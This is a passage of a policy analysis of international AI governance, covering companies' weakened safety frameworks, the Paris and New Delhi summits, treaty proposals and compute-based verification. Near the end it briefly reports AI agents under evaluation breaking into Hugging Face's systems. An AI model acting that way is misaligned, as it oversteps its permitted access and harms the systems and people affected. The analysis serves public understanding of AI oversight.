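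Several of the gaps concern commitments the companies had made in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, because the thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. An outsider would probably struggle to tell whether a model had crossed such a threshold. For major decisions, including a pause in development, most companies wrote that they "may consider" acting or would act "as appropriate". Safeguards against loss of control were mostly open research plans, and almost no company had a process for finding kinds of risk not already listed.

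xAI shows how this can go. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final framework came out in August without them. The company had never adopted the draft, so it broke no formal rule. But a threshold is of little use if the developer can remove it after a model has passed it.

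Companies have also changed their frameworks considerably since publishing them. Zhu traced each commitment across 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had tied one threshold to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from 2020–2024 rates. It later dropped the figure and referred only to "historical rates". The companies also added 173 new commitments.

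In Seoul, the companies had promised to explain such changes publicly. Zhu found that when a company did publish an account of a revision, readers could not identify 64% of the significant changes from it. The figure falls to 30% if a vague reference to the type of commitment is enough to identify a change. The accounts omitted changes that weakened commitments more often than changes that improved them. xAI gave no explanation for four successive revisions. Zhu coded the changes with the help of language models and without a second human coder, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the direction of the results held when other models repeated part of the coding.

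None of this proves that the companies behave recklessly, because Stelling and colleagues judged documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Bengio and colleagues note that no standardised external audits exist to settle the question. But Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

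### The network of safety institutes

In their statement of intent, the leaders expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network" for AI safety science. Ministers added that their institutes planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines. The leaders also called for "complementarity and interoperability" in methods, meaning that a test result from one country should make sense in another.

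The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China did not join.

For that meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had already released. The test covered general academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages, but it was mainly a trial of whether institutes could run the same test and get comparable results. Members followed it in 2025 with an exercise on safeguards in ten languages and another on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. These exercises helped the institutes improve their methods, but none of them determined whether a developer could release a model. The tests closest to what governments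 had discussed at Bletchley took place outside the network. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, with access the companies gave voluntarily.

Days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. It told the institute to concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and to leave out bias and freedom of speech. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. In December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

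"Safety" had disappeared from all three names within about a year. The British institute's new name arguably brought its work closer to the severe risks that ministers had described in Seoul. The American change was more of a break, because an institute that must protect its own industry from foreign rules is unlikely to help prepare shared ones. The network still gives governments a technical channel that a future agreement on verification could use, but it has no authority to inspect developers, and China is not a member.

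### From voluntary frameworks to law

Two large jurisdictions have since given the frameworks legal weight. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, review it at least every 12 months, and send the office each update within five business days, with an account of how and why the framework changed. Signing is voluntary, but the act's duties also apply to providers that do not sign.

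California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine still changes the status of the Seoul promises, because a developer covered by SB 53 that writes down a threshold and then ignores it now risks a penalty as well as bad publicity. The risk of a fine also gives companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely.

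New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In November 2026, California released next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The US government has stayed with voluntary promises. In September 2026, six companies signed a pact with the White House on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

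The best evidence of how much of this goes back to Seoul is a finding that California's legislators wrote into SB 53, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and cases, reproduces. The legislators noted that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. This is close to how one would expect a nonbinding commitment to become law, with legislators requiring a common practice once its gaps are clear. Seoul had helped make the practice common by giving companies a shared template and a deadline.

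But the finding does not mention Seoul, and three leading developers had frameworks without prompting from the summit. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces SB 53's approach to a domestic document, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, and describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's. Seoul cannot be the origin of the basic duties in the EU's AI Act, because EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the companies signed in Seoul. The code of practice came later and relies on the same kind of framework, so Seoul could plausibly have influenced it.

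The Seoul summit therefore probably made these laws easier to write, but it is much less clear that it was necessary for them. The laws have also not yet made it easier to hold companies to their frameworks. Zhu found that developers' accounts of their revisions left out 60% of significant changes in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those completed afterwards. There were only eight pairs of versions to compare, so the difference may mean little.

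## How Paris and New Delhi changed the subject

Besides dropping shared risk thresholds, governments wrote less about safety and frontier AI after Seoul. In Paris they wrote little about safety and nothing about frontier AI, and in New Delhi they mentioned neither. The table compares the main declaration from each summit, using the leaders' text for Seoul.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
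|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 800 | 890 |
| First endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | 10 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 86 countries and two organisations |
| Uses of "safety" | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Uses of "risk" | 18 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses of "catastrophic" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses of "frontier" | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
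| Dated undertaking | To meet again in 2024 | None | None, only a list of coming events | None |

The declaration texts come from the UK government's Bletchley paper and its *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), a page from the Prime Minister of Canada with the Paris text (2025), and the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The word counts exclude titles, headings and lists of endorsers. The count for "risk" includes "risks" and "risk-based". The count for "safety" includes names such as "AI Safety Summit", but not the words "safe" or "security".

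Relative to length, "safety" appears about as often in the Seoul declaration as in the Bletchley declaration, but "risk" appears much less often. The use of "safety" fell sharply in Paris. None of the three later declarations contains a close equivalent of "catastrophic", such as "severe" or "serious harm". The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi declaration.

A count like this is crude because it gives a passing mention the same weight as a promise. Two of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement, for example, come from one sentence praising the earlier summits. The result also depends on the choice of text, since the ministers in Seoul wrote far more about severe risks than their leaders did. The hosts' aims and the order of events are better evidence of why a text changed, which a word count cannot show.

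### What France wanted from the Paris summit

France had chosen its direction long before the summit opened. In May 2024, the leaders in Seoul were already looking forward to an "AI Action Summit" in France. A working group on AI governance then met for seven months, with members from 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, described a "broad lens" that included technical standards and ethics guidelines as well as safety frameworks.

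According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism about AI. The summit's main themes were investment, culture, environmental sustainability and access for poorer countries. France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped its summit at 100 people from about 30. The larger attendance made consensus much harder, CSIS notes, but suited France's aim of attracting investment in its AI sector. The French government announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion.

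The governments that signed the Paris statement listed six priorities:

- wider access to AI;
- open, ethical and trustworthy systems;
- innovation without market concentration;
- good effects on work;
- environmental sustainability;
- better-coordinated international governance.

The signatories of the Paris statement announced a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", which would support projects in areas such as data, computing power and audits. They welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and backed a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

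The Paris statement covered safety in one short paragraph near the end. The governments agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "Trust and Safety", praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. They did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. They also did not mention the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which had come out shortly before the summit and covered all three.

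### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

Reuters reported that the United States gave no immediate reason for staying out. The best public guide to its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February 2025. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance (2025) told the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". His best-known line, which introduces the transcript *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*, was that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety".

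He made four main points. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard" and the United States the preferred partner of other countries. Excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". The administration would pursue AI growth that created jobs for American workers.

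Vance also argued that restricting AI development now would unfairly benefit the companies already ahead. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act and its data protection law, the GDPR, and warned that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. But he did call for "international regulatory regimes" that encourage the creation of AI technology instead of strangling it.

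The Paris statement contained no regulation of the kind Vance attacked, so fear of regulation cannot fully explain the American refusal to sign. CSIS reports that the Americans objected to the text's emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. If that is right, their complaint had nothing to do with the weak treatment of frontier risk, and a stronger safety text would hardly have won them over. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) notes that China signed, to the surprise of some observers.

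Britain gave almost the opposite reason. A government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* agreed with much of the text but said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". According to PYMNTS, a British government source objected to specific language that Britain had been unable to amend.

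According to a note in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), the hosts had limited the statement to civil uses of AI, as at previous summits. So Britain could not reasonably have expected a text on military AI, but it could have expected something on civil systems that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, since the Bletchley Declaration had named cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Not everyone believed the British explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI policy, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The prime minister's office denied that it was following the Trump administration. UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

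### Criticism of Paris and the case for a wider agenda

CSIS reports that many of the civil society groups that had welcomed Bletchley were extremely disappointed. The Future of Life Institute found the Paris statement so vague and unambitious that it called on countries not to sign. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He thought AI systems might have the combined abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030, and he considered the discussions in Paris far too slow for that timeline.

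Amodei wanted governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, including through outside evaluators, but he did not ask for a treaty. He also put keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries at the top of his list. That aim is hard to combine with a binding agreement that includes China, which would have little reason to accept limits that kept it behind. The opportunity he thought governments had missed was therefore different from the one treaty advocates have in mind.

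The Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green made the broader complaint stated in the title of their paper, *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*. Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits because they wanted governments to focus instead on existing multilateral commitments, such as the planned UN scientific panel. This is some of the better evidence for the displacement claim, because these officials evidently saw the summits as competing with other work. But the alternatives they named were not treaty negotiations either.

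France had an argument for its agenda besides attracting investors. In his closing address, Macron favoured cutting red tape but insisted that AI also needed regulation, or people would reject it as unreliable, Hallam reported. On this view, rules help AI to spread, so there is still reason to discuss them at a summit about adoption. The wider agenda also included subjects that had barely come up at Bletchley. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, written for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp credited the summit with permanently establishing the sustainability of AI itself as a subject in international politics.

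New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* credited the organisers with giving poorer countries a part in the discussions. But it called for future declarations to address those countries' specific problems in more detail and to include more commitments that they had initiated. People with quite different priorities therefore found the Paris text too vague, and the promises on the newly added subjects were not much firmer than those on safety.

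### The New Delhi Declaration

India organised its February 2026 summit around seven themes, which it called "chakras". Under each theme, the governments recognised or took note of at least one voluntary product.

| Theme | What governments noted or recognised |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
| Economic growth and social good | A collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy |
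| Secure and trusted AI | A shared library of tools, benchmarks and best practices |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles on efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

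Governments "take note of" documents six times in the declaration, which is about the weakest way to acknowledge them. They never use "resolve", the verb used for the four main commitments at Bletchley, and they do not mention any of the earlier summits.

The New Delhi declaration's passage on secure and trusted AI comes closest to the summits' original subject. At Bletchley, governments had called "deepening our understanding" of the risks "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they declared that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The later wording refers to "security aspects" instead of risks and calls the work important instead of urgent. The governments also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policy frameworks that enable innovation.

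Companies also made voluntary commitments at the summit. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes one on testing AI systems across languages and cultures. Organisations and governments are to develop datasets, benchmarks and expertise for languages that existing tests cover poorly, using tools and methods of their choice. The main aim is to make AI work better for more people. In Seoul, by contrast, companies had promised tests to determine when a model was too dangerous to release. Multilingual testing can still help with safety, as in the safety institutes' joint exercise on safeguards.

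The number of endorsers kept rising after the summit. On 21 February, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed the declaration, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry later listed 90 countries and two organisations. The United States endorsed the declaration, as did China, which kept a low profile in New Delhi.

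### Why the United States endorsed this text

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the American delegation. On Friday 20 February, the day before the declaration appeared, he told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." AFP's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) noted that he spoke ahead of an expected leaders' statement on how to handle the technology.

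In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) welcomed the move from "safety" to "action" to "impact" in how governments described the summits. But he suspected the change was mostly "cosmetic", because too many international forums, including the UN's dialogue on AI governance, still had "a general atmosphere of fear". He argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He called climate and equity "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for bureaucracy.

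The American endorsement does not contradict the speech, because the New Delhi Declaration does not call for global governance. It never uses the word "governance", which appears five times in the Paris statement. The declaration also omits the Paris references to human rights, gender equality and a long list of UN and other multilateral initiatives. It still covers energy, but mainly in terms of building efficient systems. The governments promised to respect "national sovereignty" and devoted most of the text to spreading the use of AI, the subject Kratsios wanted to discuss.

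Kratsios also announced measures to help other countries buy American AI systems, including finance from four US agencies and a new World Bank fund, and technical volunteers from the Peace Corps. Endorsing the host's declaration had no downside for the United States and probably made this offer more welcome. In the same speech, he advised countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", a description that critics could apply to the declaration itself.

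Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found the endorsement noteworthy after the refusal in Paris, and pointed out that Kratsios had also described regulatory and other policy frameworks as necessary. He meant national frameworks and held that AI governance "must be local", so the endorsement gives little indication of whether Washington would accept an international duty.

Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. In Paris, it refused to sign, saying that the statement was unclear on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. A year later, it endorsed a text that did not mention governance and had only a vague sentence on security. British policy may have changed, but Britain probably had other reasons for refusing in Paris besides those it gave.

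### Three explanations for the shift

The host governments' interests explain much of the change in subject. Britain opened the series with a summit on frontier safety while it was building a safety institute. France wanted investment. India wanted to promote the use of AI and to secure a larger role for countries other than the United States and China. In NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, described India as the country that most confidently rejects the idea of AI as a race between those two powers. Each host could choose the theme, the guests and the starting text, so the subject could change without a general loss of interest in safety.

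Another explanation is that the summits grew to include many poorer countries, whose governments had more pressing concerns than frontier models. Submissions to the United Nations give this some support. The organisers of the first UN dialogue on AI governance, in July 2026, received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and access) first. Most other groups put safety first.

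But this explains what governments added better than what they removed. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined the Bletchley Declaration, which covers both catastrophic harm and the development gap. India and Kenya also signed the ministers' statement in Seoul, which mentions models that evade human oversight. So poorer countries had accepted strong language on safety when a host proposed it. The New Delhi text is also about 250 words shorter than the Bletchley one, so lack of space doesn't explain the removals.

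The dates are evidence against the idea that the change of administration in Washington changed the subject in Paris. The name "AI Action Summit" was public in May 2024, almost six months before the American election, and President Biden's government had signed the declaration that contained it. The EU's member states approved the Paris statement on 6 February 2025, five days before Vance spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The Trump administration had then been in office for less than three weeks. It could have pressed for late changes, but the final text kept the language that the Americans reportedly disliked.

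The American explanation is more convincing for New Delhi. The text differs from the Paris statement largely in ways that would have made it acceptable to Kratsios. The hosts were still revising it late in the process. EU delegations received a version on 10 February that the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) describes as revised. Nolan reported that the final declaration came out on Saturday evening, when many had expected it on Friday. These facts would fit late bargaining with Washington, but they would also fit a host that wanted a short, uncontroversial text and as many endorsers as possible. No public record shows who asked for what.

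Host interests are therefore the best single explanation for the shift in Paris, and American preferences probably moved the New Delhi text further that way. Other governments may have needed little persuasion. In June 2026, 34 countries joined the United States in a separate statement on a pro-growth approach to AI, according to Tanner and colleagues.

None of the four declarations contains a negotiating mandate, although any of the hosts could have put one on the agenda. As with Bletchley, it is fair to criticize the hosts for lacking ambition, but the omission is not evidence for the displacement claim.

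### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back among the official aims, but in general terms and alongside innovation. The organisers have left the framework open enough that they can respond to new developments.

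The Swiss government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to help shape the 2027 Geneva summit. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the aim is to develop "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that outlast the event. None of the published aims is to negotiate a treaty. When the Council first considered hosting, though, it saw a chance to highlight the importance of international law and fundamental rights, as well as Switzerland's position as a centre of research and innovation.

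Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in July 2026 that Switzerland would emphasise the participation of developing countries. He also wanted closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses of AI, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). Swissinfo reported that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

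## Treaty proposals and the United Nations route

No summit host put a treaty on the agenda, but during 2023 AI developers, academics and campaigners published several designs for a binding agreement, or for an agency that could enforce one. Most were outlines that gave more detail on what an agreement should achieve than on how to get rival states to join it, check on each other and stay in.

### Calls for an AI version of the nuclear agency

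The best-known proposal came from the leaders of OpenAI, an AI developer that would itself have been subject to inspection. *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023) suggested an international authority for AI as a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. The authority would cover any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Developers might also agree, with the authority's backing, to cap the yearly growth of frontier capabilities.

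OpenAI did not suggest where the threshold should lie or what should happen to a country that refused to join. It thought companies could first adopt parts of the regime voluntarily, and individual countries could then write them into law. Events since Seoul have roughly followed that order, with voluntary frameworks first and then laws such as California's, but the agency has not been created.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea within weeks. In June 2023, he said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by what the International Agency of Atomic Energy is today", according to Xinhua's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Only member states can create such an agency, but the Secretary-General can appoint a high-level advisory body, and Guterres announced that he would.

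The Australian broadcaster SBS reported at the time that Rishi Sunak also supported global AI safety regulation. If so, he had largely dropped that position by the autumn, when he argued against a rush to regulate and his government published summit objectives that did not include an agency. No government is on record as having formally proposed what OpenAI suggested.

The academic designs of 2023 varied widely in ambition. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible institutions:

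- a commission to build expert consensus on AI's risks and opportunities;
- an organisation to set safety standards and help countries apply them;
- a partnership to spread access to advanced AI;
- a joint project for safety research.

Only the standards organisation would have had any power over developers, and Ho and colleagues wrote that it would "possibly" monitor compliance. They doubted that standards could keep up with the technology and did not know how to persuade states to take part. They also thought adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, although safety might be a shared interest of the major powers.

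Governments have since set up something like the commission, in the form of the *International AI Safety Report* and a UN scientific panel. The network of safety institutes does a little of the joint research, but nobody has set up the organisation that could check compliance.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed giving a single international facility a monopoly on developing advanced AI. Andrea Miotti also co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft under which states would ban training AI with more than an agreed amount of computing power. No government adopted either plan. An obvious obstacle to MAGIC was that the United States would have had to halt its leading AI companies' most advanced work in return for a share in a laboratory that had not been built.

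### The treaty letter before Bletchley

In an open letter publicised on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the signatories asked the participating governments for a working group at the summit to draw up a blueprint for an AI safety treaty. PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese AI governance expert Yi Zeng among the signatories, as well as Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy, who were going to the summit.

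The treaty would bind states to limits on the computing power used to train any one model. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, which reproduces parts of the letter, includes a procedure for lowering these limits as algorithms improve. A compliance commission would monitor the parties. States that joined would share in a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN. They would also get access to AI models kept within safe limits, which was meant to reduce the incentive to race.

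The letter's organiser, Tolga Bilge, was also lead author of a separate draft treaty, which the group called a first attempt at a concrete blueprint. By the time of the Bletchley summit, advocates had an outline, a draft and a modest procedural request, but no government to sponsor them. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat who had worked on nuclear treaties, called the plan feasible but said the leading powers lacked "the political will".

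Of the 2023 proposals, this request comes closest to supporting the displacement claim, because governments at the summit could have set up the working group and did not. But officials had aimed to settle the declaration's wording five days before the letter came out, which left almost no chance of adding a new process. The letter's signatories also chose the summit as the place to start treaty work, so they evidently saw it as a possible route to a treaty rather than a rival to one.

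### Proposals since Bletchley

Later proposals have been more detailed. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) suggested a framework convention with a stricter protocol attached. Under the protocol, states would prohibit AI that posed an extreme risk to humanity until sufficient safety measures existed, and would confine some other work to an international laboratory. The system would include a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to monitor compliance and a mechanism for settling disputes. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but it would eventually have to apply to all states.

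The treaty proposed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) would require states to oversee developers strictly once a training run passed a compute threshold. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's security and its management. The international network of safety institutes, which has no power over developers today, would supervise the audits. It could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable, which is why advocates call the treaty "conditional".

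In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that no country would allow, with robust enforcement. Maria Ressa, later co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, announced the call as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly. By early December 2026, no UN body had a mandate to negotiate such an agreement.

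### One draft from limits to withdrawal

The proposal closest to a text that states could negotiate over comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders believe that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Its technical governance team published a draft agreement in November 2025. The United States and China would lead the coalition behind it.

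The draft's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Parties would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. They would cap further training of an existing model at 10<sup>23</sup>. Developers already exceed these limits by a wide margin, so the agreement would stop the development of new frontier models. Parties would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect.

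To monitor the limits, parties would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move it to a registered facility, where inspectors could check how it is used. States could also rely on their own intelligence services and ask for inspections of suspicious sites.

The draft's most drastic part is enforcement, which would let member states take "protective actions" against any state that appeared to be building superintelligence, including one that had never joined. These actions could go as far as disabling or destroying the state's hardware. Since a treaty cannot bind outsiders, the draft depends on force against them. The UN Charter generally forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation.

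A party could withdraw on a year's notice under the "supreme interests" clause usual in arms control treaties, but during that year it would have to help show that it could not build the banned systems after leaving. A government that expects to win the AI race would find this condition especially hard to accept.

MIRI's team concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a book by the institute's leaders. According to its notes, governments built the nuclear regime from separate agreements over several decades, and the 1991 START treaty, which cut American and Soviet arsenals, alone took nine years.

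### The employees' request for tools

In the same notes, MIRI rejects a more cautious course, in which governments would only prepare the option of stopping AI research later, because it thinks the time for that has passed. A much larger group of people in the industry has since asked for almost exactly this option.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on technical and institutional ways to control the speed of automated AI development. The first 1,134 signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, among others (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The list later reached 1,171 names, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

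The letter's request would not bind anyone. The signatories did not specify a limit, the parties or an agency, and they did not mention a treaty. They argued that companies and countries face too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. The letter is therefore better evidence of demand for an agreement than of readiness for one. In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that developers "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

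Some treaty advocates have changed their view of where to begin. Eli Lifland helped run the 2023 treaty letter and co-wrote *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. A week after the employees' letter, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that it may be better to start with American rules and expand them later. It argued that this would slow China too, since Chinese developers would have weaker American models to copy or steal from.

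### What inspectors could check

Advanced chips are easier to count than any other input to a frontier model. A few companies make nearly all of them in factories that take years to build. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders thought that tracking computing power and energy use might make an international authority workable.

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the most computing it could have done. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at full speed. At a realistic 40% of that speed, it completes roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations in 100 days. Dividing the number of operations in a training run by this figure gives the number of chips needed to finish it in 100 days. The power figures below assume 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling.

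| Operations in the training run | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power draw |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 3 | 4 kilowatts |

A site with 29,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling, and it leaves a trail of purchases. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but the site would still be hard to hide. A site with 290 chips could pass for an ordinary server room. The table also helps explain MIRI's limit of 16 chips, which would need about five years at the same speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

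Counting a data centre's chips does not show whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, and the two uses may look much alike from outside. Researchers have suggested that developers keep records of each training run, so that inspectors could repeat small parts of it and compare the results. But the inspectors would need some access to the model and its data, which are commercial secrets and increasingly matters of national security. *Treaty-Following AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists "potentially unpalatable" monitoring among the main obstacles to agreements on advanced AI. As a remedy, it proposes building AI agents that refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty, though states would then have to verify that each other's agents were built that way.

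Other things are even harder to check. A state might keep undeclared chips that it bought before the treaty. A finished model is a file that someone can copy, so inspectors could not be sure they had found every copy. A better training method, which can make every compute limit less effective, may exist only in a few researchers' heads.

### How falling compute needs weaken the limits

A compute limit works only as long as dangerous models need a lot of computing power. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. If that decline came entirely from better algorithms, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2023 would take 10<sup>24</sup> in 2027, which would move its developer from the top row of the table to the third.

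On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published internal data on how its models had improved in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including some that set new performance records. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and considered training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do.

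Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs alone may miss capable models. Because of that threshold, he said, the rules had not covered an incident in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had treated 10<sup>26</sup> as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, but has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's own models than of most competitors', which makes the advice more credible.

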